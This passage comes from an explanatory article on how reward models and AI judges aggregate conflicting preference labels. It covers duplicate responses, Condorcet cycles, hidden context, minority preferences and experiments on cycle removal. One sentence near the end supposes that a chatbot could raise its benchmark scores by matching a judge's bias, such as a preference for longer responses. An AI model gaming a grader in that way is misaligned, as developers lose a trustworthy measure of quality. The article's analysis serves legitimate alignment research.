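Total wins depend on which responses are compared, so adding near-copies of a response can change the result. Suppose the chatbot generates two more versions of a with slightly different wording. Labelers split 5–5 between the versions and judge each of them against b and c as before. Each version of a now has 6 + 6 + 5 + 5 = 22 wins, while b has 4 + 4 + 4 + 9 = 21, so the logistic fit puts a first even though nobody's preferences have changed. This is a practical concern because language models often generate many paraphrases of one answer.

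Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang. Each response gets a weight equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. Near-copies split one region, so the three versions of a in the example would share the weight that a had alone, and b would come first again. Reweighting removes the effect of duplicates but keeps Borda's way of settling disagreements. It also requires a measure of distance between responses, and the result depends on the measure the developer chooses.

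So far, each response could have any score. Real reward models calculate scores from features of the responses, which is how they can score responses no labeler has seen. Changing one parameter therefore changes many scores at once. Ge and colleagues proved that a reward model linear in its features can rank one response above another even when every labeler prefers the second.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that a similar reversal can happen with a single, consistent labeler. The following numbers fit the paper's example. Response a has features (1, 0), b has (0, 0) and c has (−0.1, 0.1). The labeler values the second feature twice as much as the first and so ranks them a, c, b. The developer fits one weight per feature, with a limit of 1 on the length of the weight vector. Weights of about (0.45, 0.89) agree with all three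 labels and have a total loss of 1.68. Weights of about (1.00, 0.06) have a lower loss, 1.34, even though they wrongly put b above c.

The comparisons of a with b and of a with c both depend mainly on the first feature, where the differences are large. Putting most of the limited weight on that feature makes the model more confident in two correct labels but reverses the third. Minimizing disagreements over the same set of weights would have contradicted no labels. With several labelers, no explicit limit on the weights is needed, because conflicting labels penalize large gaps in both directions.

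Hollender and Kraiczy treat written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. A response that is worse than another by every principle can still receive the higher score. They prove that this can happen even if the linear model is replaced with a polynomial of any fixed degree, or with a neural network that has one hidden layer of fixed width, given suitable limits on the network's parameters. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks.

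Hollender and Kraiczy find that, in an idealized case, a linear reward model never reverses a unanimous preference. In this case, at least two voters differ, and the differences between compared responses have the same length and point in all directions equally often. Rescaling can equalize the lengths. To balance the directions, they suggest reweighting the comparisons or collecting more, but they leave the details to future work.

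Even in the ideal case, the fit can contradict a majority. Hollender and Kraiczy are unsure whether this is a fault. If 51 percent of voters favor one direction and 49 percent another, majority rule follows only the first, and a small change in the shares would switch it entirely to the second. A logistic fit would move gradually between them.

### When majorities form a cycle

Suppose three labelers compare each pair of three responses. Two choose a over b, two choose b over c, and two choose c over a. This is a Condorcet cycle, and it can arise even if every labeler is consistent. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) give the standard case in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*: one labeler ranks the responses a > b > c, another b > c > a, and the third c > a > b.

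Each of these three rankings contradicts four of the nine labels, and the other three rankings contradict five. Minimizing disagreements therefore leaves a three-way tie, and a program that returns one ranking has to choose arbitrarily. Each response has three wins, so the logistic fit gives all of them the same score. That avoids an arbitrary choice but loses the 2–1 majorities, because the scores would be the same if every comparison had been an even split.

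Liu and colleagues prove that, if no pair is tied, some reward model can reproduce all the majorities if and only if they contain no Condorcet cycle. Scores, like rankings, cannot reproduce a cycle. Without a cycle, the majorities form a ranking, and any scores in that order reproduce them.

The theorem concerns whether suitable scores exist, but training may not find them even when they do. In the example with ten labels per pair, minimizing disagreements gives the majority ranking a, b, c, but the logistic fit does not.

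Liu and colleagues also estimated how common cycles are. When they randomly drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three responses, about 6 percent of the draws produced a cycle. They also prove that if at least three labelers rank the responses at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. This holds even if some responses are more popular than others, as long as the differences in popularity stay within fixed limits.

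They conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences, but a single cycle may make very little difference. A thousand responses form 499,500 pairs, and if the only cycle involves three responses, one ranking can match the majority on every pair except one. Assuming random rankings also makes cycles more common than they would be if labelers largely agreed.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, measure the loss in a more graded way. They compare a reward model's average logistic loss with the lowest possible one, which a model would have if it predicted the share of labels for every pair exactly. They call the difference the excess loss, and prove that it splits into two parts:

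excess loss = average D(p, p̃) + average D(p̃, q)

Here p is the true share of labels for a pair and q is the share that the scores imply. Most reward models first convert each response into a list of numbers, called its representation, and responses with the same representation must get the same score. The middle term p̃ is the average share over all pairs with identical representations. D(p, q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse q predicts the labels than p does.

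The first part, the embedding loss, comes from treating different responses as the same. The second, the agreement cost, comes from fitting a single set of scores to the preferences that remain. In the 2–1 cycle, a representation that separates all three responses has no embedding loss, so the whole excess loss of 0.057 per label is agreement cost. If the representation instead merges a and c, every pair appears evenly split, because labelers choose a over b two-thirds of the time and c over b one-third of the time, which averages to one half. The agreement cost is then zero and the embedding loss is 0.057.

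Dong and colleagues argue that a richer representation lowers the embedding loss but exposes more cycles, so the best level of detail may lie in between. But with unlimited labels and no other restriction on the scores, extra detail cannot make the best possible fit worse, because the reward model can ignore it. In the cycle, the total stays at 0.057 either way. A higher agreement cost then means the representation has revealed a previously hidden conflict. With limited labels, however, extra detail can make the actual fit worse.

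Excess loss does not show whether there is a cycle, either. In the example with ten labels per pair, the majorities form a ranking, yet excess loss is 0.048 per label, almost as high as in the cycle, because the scores do not reproduce the margins.

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) suggests a way to see what the scores leave out. It starts with a table that has a number for each pair, and separates the part that scores can express from the rest. One choice for the numbers is the log odds, which is 0.41 for a 6–4 result and 2.20 for a 9–1 result. Averaging each response's row gives scores of 0.27 for a, 0.60 for b and −0.87 for c, in the same order as the logistic fit. Subtracting the score gaps from the table leaves 0.73 for a over b, 0.73 for b over c and 0.73 for c over a. A reward model keeps only the scores, so it loses this remainder, which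 is a perfect cycle even though the majorities contain none.

Methods that train directly on the table can use both parts. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average. For the 2–1 cycle, that mix gives each response a third of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the method mixes responses exactly when no single response beats all the others. In the example with ten labels per pair, a beats the others, so without a penalty for departing from the original chatbot, the method would always give a. The four in ten labelers who chose b over a would have no more influence than they would under a ranking.

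### Frames that reverse a label

Labels can also conflict because labelers were asked different questions. Suppose response a explains how to pick a lock and response b declines to. Every labeler chooses a when asked which response is more helpful, and b when asked which is less harmful. Both methods rank a first if 60 of 100 labels come from the first question, and b first if only 40 do. The ranking depends on which question the developer asked more often, much as a company could determine the privacy ranking by choosing between opt-in and opt-out forms.

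In both cases everyone answered each question consistently, but the smallest disagreement count is 40, which could be mistaken for carelessness by the labelers. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences the labels but is not an input to the reward model. They point to a public dataset from Anthropic in which half the labels compare responses for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. A reward model fitted to the combined data has to settle conflicts between the two goals without any input showing which goal a label refers to.

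If the developer recorded the question, the reward model can take it as an input and give separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. Someone still has to decide how to balance the scores, but that decision is explicit and no longer depends on how many labels of each kind the developer collected. This does not help with frames that nobody recorded, such as labelers' different interpretations of the same instructions.

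### Minorities and contested pairs

Neither method can distinguish a minority's consistent preference from mistakes. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students in the United States. If 80 percent of labels favor leaving this information out, both methods rank the response without it first and count the other 20 percent of labels as errors.

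Suppose also that the information is worth 10 units to each low-income student and inconveniences each of the others by 1 unit. Including it would then bring an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. Labels that record only which response someone prefers don't show the size of either effect. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always find the order of average utilities from such labels, however many there are, so choosing a different loss would not solve the problem. They also caution that giving more weight to intense preferences would favor whoever holds the most extreme views.

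The output also hides which comparisons are contested. A ranking doesn't show this at all, because it places one response above the other whether the result was 51–49 or 99–1. Logistic scores can show some of it, since a larger majority generally means a larger gap, but they are limited because each response has only one score for all its comparisons. In the example with ten labels per pair, a beat c by 6–4 and b beat c by 9–1, yet the fitted scores imply 74 and 76 percent. Someone who saw only the scores would think the two comparisons were about equally settled.

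Training can then magnify small gaps. The scores of a and b differ by only 0.15. If the original chatbot gives all three responses equally often, the formula above implies that with β at 10, the trained chatbot gives b 81 percent of the time and a 19 percent. With β at 30, it gives b 99 percent of the time, even though most labelers preferred a to b.

### Keeping several reward functions

One reason developers could keep more than one reward function is uncertainty about which ranking fits best. In the example with ten labels per pair, a tolerance of two extra disagreements keeps both the rankings a, b, c and b, a, c. They agree only that c is worst, so a cautious developer would train the chatbot to avoid c and leave the balance between a and b alone. As an earlier section explained, the tolerance is hard to choose. With ten thousand labels per pair in the same proportions, hardly any uncertainty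 would remain about the majority ranking, and the set would shrink to a, b, c even though 40 percent of the labels comparing a and b still favored b.

The other reason is to represent people who disagree, since collecting more labels will not remove their disagreement. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a weighted collection of reward functions. The functions and weights are chosen so that, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of functions that score one response higher matches the share of labelers who prefer it. The method does not require knowing which group a labeler belongs to.

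Such a collection can reproduce a Condorcet cycle. Three equally weighted reward functions, with the rankings a > b > c, b > c > a, and c > a > b, give the 2–1 majorities that no single reward function can. In the Pell Grant example, a fifth of the collection would favor including the information.

The labels do not determine the collection of rankings, however. The ten-label example fits the population described earlier, in which 50 percent rank the responses a, b, c, 40 percent b, c, a, and 10 percent a, c, b. It fits equally well a population in which 60 percent rank them a, b, c, 30 percent b, c, a, and 10 percent c, b, a. A developer who wanted to know how many people like c best would get 0 percent from the first collection and 10 percent from the second.

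A calibrated collection also preserves mistakes. If 10 percent of labelers accidentally choose a wrong answer to an arithmetic question, 10 percent of the collection will favor that answer. Minimizing disagreements would discard those labels, which is better when the question has a correct answer. The proposal is also expensive because it requires training a separate chatbot for each reward function. The developer must then decide which chatbot each user gets.

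Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a less demanding compromise. Their reward model gives each response a range of possible scores, described for example by a mean and a variance, and conflicting labels widen the range. Developers can then inspect the responses with wide ranges or train on a low percentile of the scores. In one of their tests, training on a low percentile cut the share of prompts where a harmful response outscored a safe one from 25 to 13 percent. The ranges show where labels conflict, but not whether the people who disagree about one response also disagree about another.

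Some facts about a population's preferences can be learned only by collecting more than one label from each person. Suppose 20 percent of labels go against the majority on each of two similar comparisons. If these are independent slips, about 4 percent of labelers will dissent both times, but if they come from a consistent minority, 20 percent will. Developers who pool their labels without recording who gave them cannot check which is the case. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per labeler are enough to work out the mix of preferences in the population.

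## What experiments with reward models and AI judges show

Many developers now get preference labels from an AI model, called a judge, instead of from people. A judge can cheaply compare every pair in a group of responses, which makes contradictions easy to count. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found cycles in judges' labels for 5 to 8 percent of prompts. When they dropped labels to remove the cycles, the chatbots they trained scored slightly higher on benchmarks, but most of the gains could be due to chance. Other experiments show that cycles are often not random errors, and dropping labels in those cases can discard real information.

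### How often judges contradict themselves

Liu, Zhang and colleagues measured contradictions on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which each prompt comes with one good response and three worse ones. The judge compares all six pairs and may call a tie. The cycle rate is the share of prompts for which the judge's labels, excluding ties, contain at least one cycle.

Among five judges, the rate ranged from 5.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 8.2 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2. A judge that flipped a coin for each pair would produce a cycle for 62.5 percent of prompts, because only 24 of the 64 possible sets of six labels match a ranking.

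The cycle rate misses many errors, though. Suppose the true order of four responses is a, b, c, d and the judge mislabels one of the six pairs. If the two responses are neighbors, such as b and c, the labels still form a ranking, with those two swapped. An error on any of the other three pairs creates a cycle. A judge that always prefers the longer response never creates a cycle, even if its choices are poor.

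A rough calculation suggests how many errors the cycle rate misses. With one set of instructions, the judge Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, picked the good response in 85.7 percent of comparisons and had a cycle rate of 6.7 percent. If 14.3 percent of its labels were independently wrong, about a third of the prompts would have cycles. Independent errors in only 2 or 3 percent of labels would produce the observed rate. Most of the judge's mistakes therefore either are consistent with one another or involve neighboring responses, and removing cycles can't correct either kind.

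A judge can also have a low cycle rate because it avoids choosing. Another set of instructions told the judge to call a tie whenever it had any doubt. The cycle rate fell to 2.3 percent, but accuracy also fell, to 76.8 percent. A judge that prefers a to b and b to c but calls a and c equal is still inconsistent, but the cycle rate does not count this.

### Which labels to drop

Finding the fewest labels to drop is hard when there are many responses, as an earlier section explained. Liu, Zhang and colleagues use a fast greedy method that Eades, Lin and Smyth published in 1993. It builds an order of the responses by repeating these steps:

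1. Move any response that has no losses against the remaining ones to the front.
2. Move any response that has no wins against the remaining ones to the back.
3. If every remaining response has both wins and losses, place the one with the most wins minus losses next from the front.

The program then drops every label that contradicts the order. A response's reward is its number of wins minus its number of losses among the remaining labels.

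For example, suppose the judge prefers a to b and c, b to c and d, c to d, and d to a. Every response has a win and a loss, so the program goes to the third step, where a and b tie with two wins and one loss each. If it takes a first, the order is a, b, c, d, and it drops only the label for d over a. If it takes b first, the other three responses still form a cycle, so it has to drop one of their labels as well as the label for a over b.

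With four responses and no tied labels, the program has to make an arbitrary choice like this whenever there is a cycle. In another case, one response beats the other three, which form a cycle among themselves. Dropping any one of the three labels in the cycle works equally well. The program picks one and gives the three responses different rewards, whereas counting wins would give them the same reward.

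In simulations by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 85.2 percent of the labels the method dropped were errors, compared with 20.1 percent of all labels. But they simulated groups of 8 to 12 responses, where each label can be checked against many others. They also assumed a true ranking and independent errors, so the simulations can't show whether real judges make errors of this kind.

### Training on the cleaned labels

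Liu, Zhang and colleagues then used the rewards to train a chatbot, Qwen3-14B, on 1,000 prompts from real conversations, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. They compared the method with simpler ways of using the judge, including Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five training runs.

| Source of the reward | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
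|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 49.1 ± 0.5 | 7.95 ± 0.02 |
| A score for each response separately | 48.4 ± 0.9 | 8.12 ± 0.08 |
| Share of comparisons won | 51.6 ± 1.0 | 8.44 ± 0.04 |
| Elo ratings | 52.0 ± 1.1 | 8.32 ± 0.04 |
| Wins minus losses after removing cycles | 52.9 ± 1.1 | 8.56 ± 0.05 |

The trained chatbot is clearly better on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, than it was before training. Most of the gain comes from training on comparisons, with or without removing cycles, since win rates alone raise the score to 51.6. Removing cycles scores 0.9 points higher than Elo ratings and 1.3 points higher than win rates. If the two methods in each comparison were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance nearly a quarter of the time for Elo ratings and about 9 percent of the time for win rates.

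The WritingBench result is stronger because the scores vary much less between runs. However, Liu, Zhang and colleagues did not get the same result when they trained a smaller chatbot with a different algorithm. In that test, removing cycles scored 8.37 and using win rates scored 8.39.

A comparison with HodgeRank, an older ranking method, also suggests how much chance matters. HodgeRank keeps every label and finds the scores whose gaps best match them. When there are no ties, each response's score is its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of responses. Training rescales the rewards within each group, so HodgeRank and win rates should then give the same results. Yet HodgeRank scored 52.5 on Arena-Hard and win rates 51.6. Unless ties make a large difference, this 0.9-point gap is mostly chance, and it is as large as the gap between Elo ratings and removing cycles.

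Breaking cycles alone is not enough to help. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues dropped a random label from each cycle until no cycles remained, the score was 51.6, the same as when they kept every label. Reversing random labels instead gave 51.0. They did not compare these methods with the obvious alternative of asking the judge about each pair several times and taking the majority answer.

The benchmarks also use AI judges, GPT-4.1 for Arena-Hard and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for WritingBench. If these models share a bias with the judge used in training, such as a preference for longer responses, a chatbot could score higher by matching that bias.

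### Are the cycles random?

The case for dropping labels depends on cycles being mostly random errors. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested two older judges on responses from groups of three chatbots. GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles for 4.0 percent of prompts when the chatbots differed clearly in quality and 8.5 percent when they were about equally good. This fits the random-error explanation, since close comparisons are easier to get wrong. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles for 21 to 23 percent of prompts whatever the gap in quality, close to the 25 percent expected from coin flips.

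Much of the inconsistency came from the order in which the judge saw the responses, which is a kind of frame. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, swapping the order reversed at least one of the three choices on more than 96 percent of prompts. With GPT-4-Turbo, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results produced 17 to 44 percent fewer cycles than using a random order.

But GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles on prompts where all three choices stayed the same after the swap. Xu and colleagues also set the judge to give its most likely answer each time, which removes most of the randomness. They suggest that the judge may apply different criteria to different pairs. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the effect of order but produced more cycles.

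Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested the random-error explanation more directly in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven open-weight models to choose between pairs of items from lists of 50, repeating each question with different wordings and with the two items in both orders. The models had to choose which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities was larger, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life.

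Suppose a model gives each item one score and adds independent random errors, all drawn from the same distribution. If it chooses a over b and b over c each at least half the time, it must choose a over c at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. The models violated this condition far more than random errors can explain, even when Chawla and colleagues analyzed each combination of wording and order separately.

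This rules out the usual model of random error, but a best-fitting ranking could still be correct. The recovery theorem for the swaps index can still apply. It does in the previous section's ten-label example, where the choices violate the condition but the majorities form a ranking.

Some of the models' choices form majority cycles. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred hitting the old woman to hitting the athlete.

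Chawla and colleagues then compared a single ranking with a mixture, in which each answer comes from one of several rankings. They fitted both to 80 percent of the pairs and predicted the choices in the other 20 percent. The mixture usually predicted at least as well, with the largest gains on the half-life and runaway-car questions. Errors correlated across items could produce similar choices, so the result does not prove that the models contain several rankings.

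The mixtures also show that cycles can come from persistent factual mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, third in two rankings that together accounted for 41 percent of its answers, but 41st in its most common ranking. Asking the model again would reproduce the conflict, and the majority answer would still be wrong.

Chawla and colleagues also fitted a mixture of rankings to people's answers to the runaway-car questions. The main ranking, with a weight of 59 percent, put saving children and pregnant women first. Another, with a weight of 26 percent, put saving high-status people such as doctors and executives first. With only a single ranking, many answers that fit the second ranking would count as errors.

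### Jokes, sushi and chatbot responses

Dong and colleagues also studied people's preferences, using three existing datasets. Jester contains joke ratings, Sushi contains rankings of sushi types, and MT-Bench contains choices between chatbot responses in multi-turn conversations. They used a language model to turn the text of each item into a representation, and varied its size.

As Dong and colleagues' theory predicts, larger representations had a lower embedding loss (from treating different items as the same) but a higher agreement cost (from fitting one set of scores to conflicting preferences). The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate size, although they state this more cautiously for MT-Bench.

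The total may have risen at larger sizes because the fitting stopped before reaching the best scores, or because the larger representations regrouped the items instead of only distinguishing more of them. Conflicting preferences alone don't explain the rise, because a reward model can ignore extra detail. A shortage of labels doesn't explain it either, since Dong and colleagues appear to have measured the loss on the same data they used to fit the scores. The experiments therefore show that coarse representations hide disagreements, but not that developers should prefer coarse representations.

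Dong and colleagues also simulated ten rounds of training. In each round, they fitted a reward model and then made high-scoring responses more common. The total loss grew over the rounds, so repeated training did not settle on a good representation by itself.

### Cycles built from several criteria

In the experiments described so far, researchers had to infer where the contradictions came from. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) built contradictions with a known source. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates each response on helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. For each prompt, they looked for three responses that form a cycle when a different criterion decides each pair. The ratings below are an invented example.

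| Response | Helpfulness | Honesty | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| b | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| c | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Option a wins over b because it is more helpful, b wins over c because it is more honest, and c wins over a because it follows instructions better. All three labels are correct. Dropping the label for c over a would remove the only information about instruction-following.

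If the developer recorded which criterion decided each pair, separate scores for each criterion could explain every label, as with the questions about helpfulness and harm in the previous section. Huang and colleagues instead trained models that can represent a cycle without that record.

One of these is the General Preference Model, an earlier design. Its simplest version represents each response as an arrow on a flat surface, and a response beats any other whose arrow lies less than a half-turn counterclockwise from its own. Three responses whose arrows are 120 degrees apart therefore form a cycle. No fourth response can beat all three, because their arrows would all have to lie within the half-turn counterclockwise from its own, and arrows within one half-turn cannot form a cycle.

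Huang and colleagues solve this by adding an ordinary score to the arrows. A response that beats all the others gets a high score, and the arrows represent the cycle among the rest. They tested the combined model on prompts with one such response and three others that formed a cycle. Its accuracy first rose from 50 to about 75 percent as it learned which response was best, then toward 100 percent as it learned the cycle. It learned to identify the best response faster than a General Preference Model with more dimensions and finished with higher accuracy. The simplest General Preference Model failed to learn the cycle.

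The experiment did not include a standard reward model, but one could match at most five of the six labels for each prompt, or 83 percent, because any ranking must contradict at least one label in the cycle.

The advantage is much smaller on ordinary preference data. Huang and colleagues trained versions of each model on a public set of about 80,000 labeled pairs and tested them on RewardBench 2.

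| Preference model | Based on Gemma 2B | Based on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General Preference Model, better version | 56.40% | 70.08% |
| Combined model, better version | 57.63% | 70.95% |

The combined model beats the better of the other two by 1.23 and 0.85 points, but Huang and colleagues report no error margins. Small design changes had effects of a similar size. For example, removing one of the model's constraints raised one version's accuracy from 70.67 to 71.25 percent. The benchmark mainly tests whether a model can identify the correct response out of four, which does not require representing cycles. The extra flexibility could help for reasons unrelated to cycles, and they acknowledge that the cyclic part may have learned some of the ordinary ranking.

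The gains were larger when the preference models were used to train a chatbot. With models based on Gemma 2B, the chatbot scored 46.8 percent on an earlier version of Arena-Hard, compared with 40.9 percent for a standard reward model. But the training also gradually shifted weight from the ordinary scores to the cyclic part, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of representing cycles. This schedule seems to matter. With preference models based on Llama 3.1 8B, the chatbot scored 41.9 percent on another benchmark under the same schedule, 40.6 percent with constant weights, and 38.7 percent when the cyclic part had more weight at first.

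### Telling a slip from a real conflict

Liu, Zhang and colleagues assume that cycles are mostly noise, while Huang and colleagues build cycles that are not noise. Both kinds of cycle can produce the same labels. For example, a judge might choose a over b, b over c and c over a. If the last choice is a slip, dropping it is right, and a cyclic model would learn the mistake. But if the three choices reflect three criteria, dropping any of them loses information, so the cyclic model is right. Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove valid preferences when cycles are real.

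Repeating the comparisons can expose occasional slips but not mistakes the judge makes consistently, such as the one about Denver. For factual questions, the developer can look up the answer. For questions of value, the developer needs to know which criterion the judge used or whose preferences the labels represent, and the pattern of wins and losses doesn't show either.

*ELSPR (2025)* applies the same idea earlier, by removing cycles from the data used to train judges. This carries the same risk. A judge trained only on consistent labels may make fewer contradictory judgments, but if removing cycles also removed one side of a real conflict, the judge will favor the other side more consistently.

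Higher benchmark scores show that cleaned labels can train better chatbots by the benchmark's standard, but not that the remaining ranking is the one people want. To test that, researchers would need to compare the ranking with choices people make under good conditions, such as having enough time and information to judge each response.

None of these studies varies how the labeling task is framed for people, and none compares a single reward model with a set of reward models trained on the same human labels. Chawla and colleagues come closest to the second comparison, but they predict AI models' choices and do not train chatbots. A direct test of framing would randomly assign labelers to different instructions, train a reward model on each group's labels, and check how often the models rank the same responses differently.
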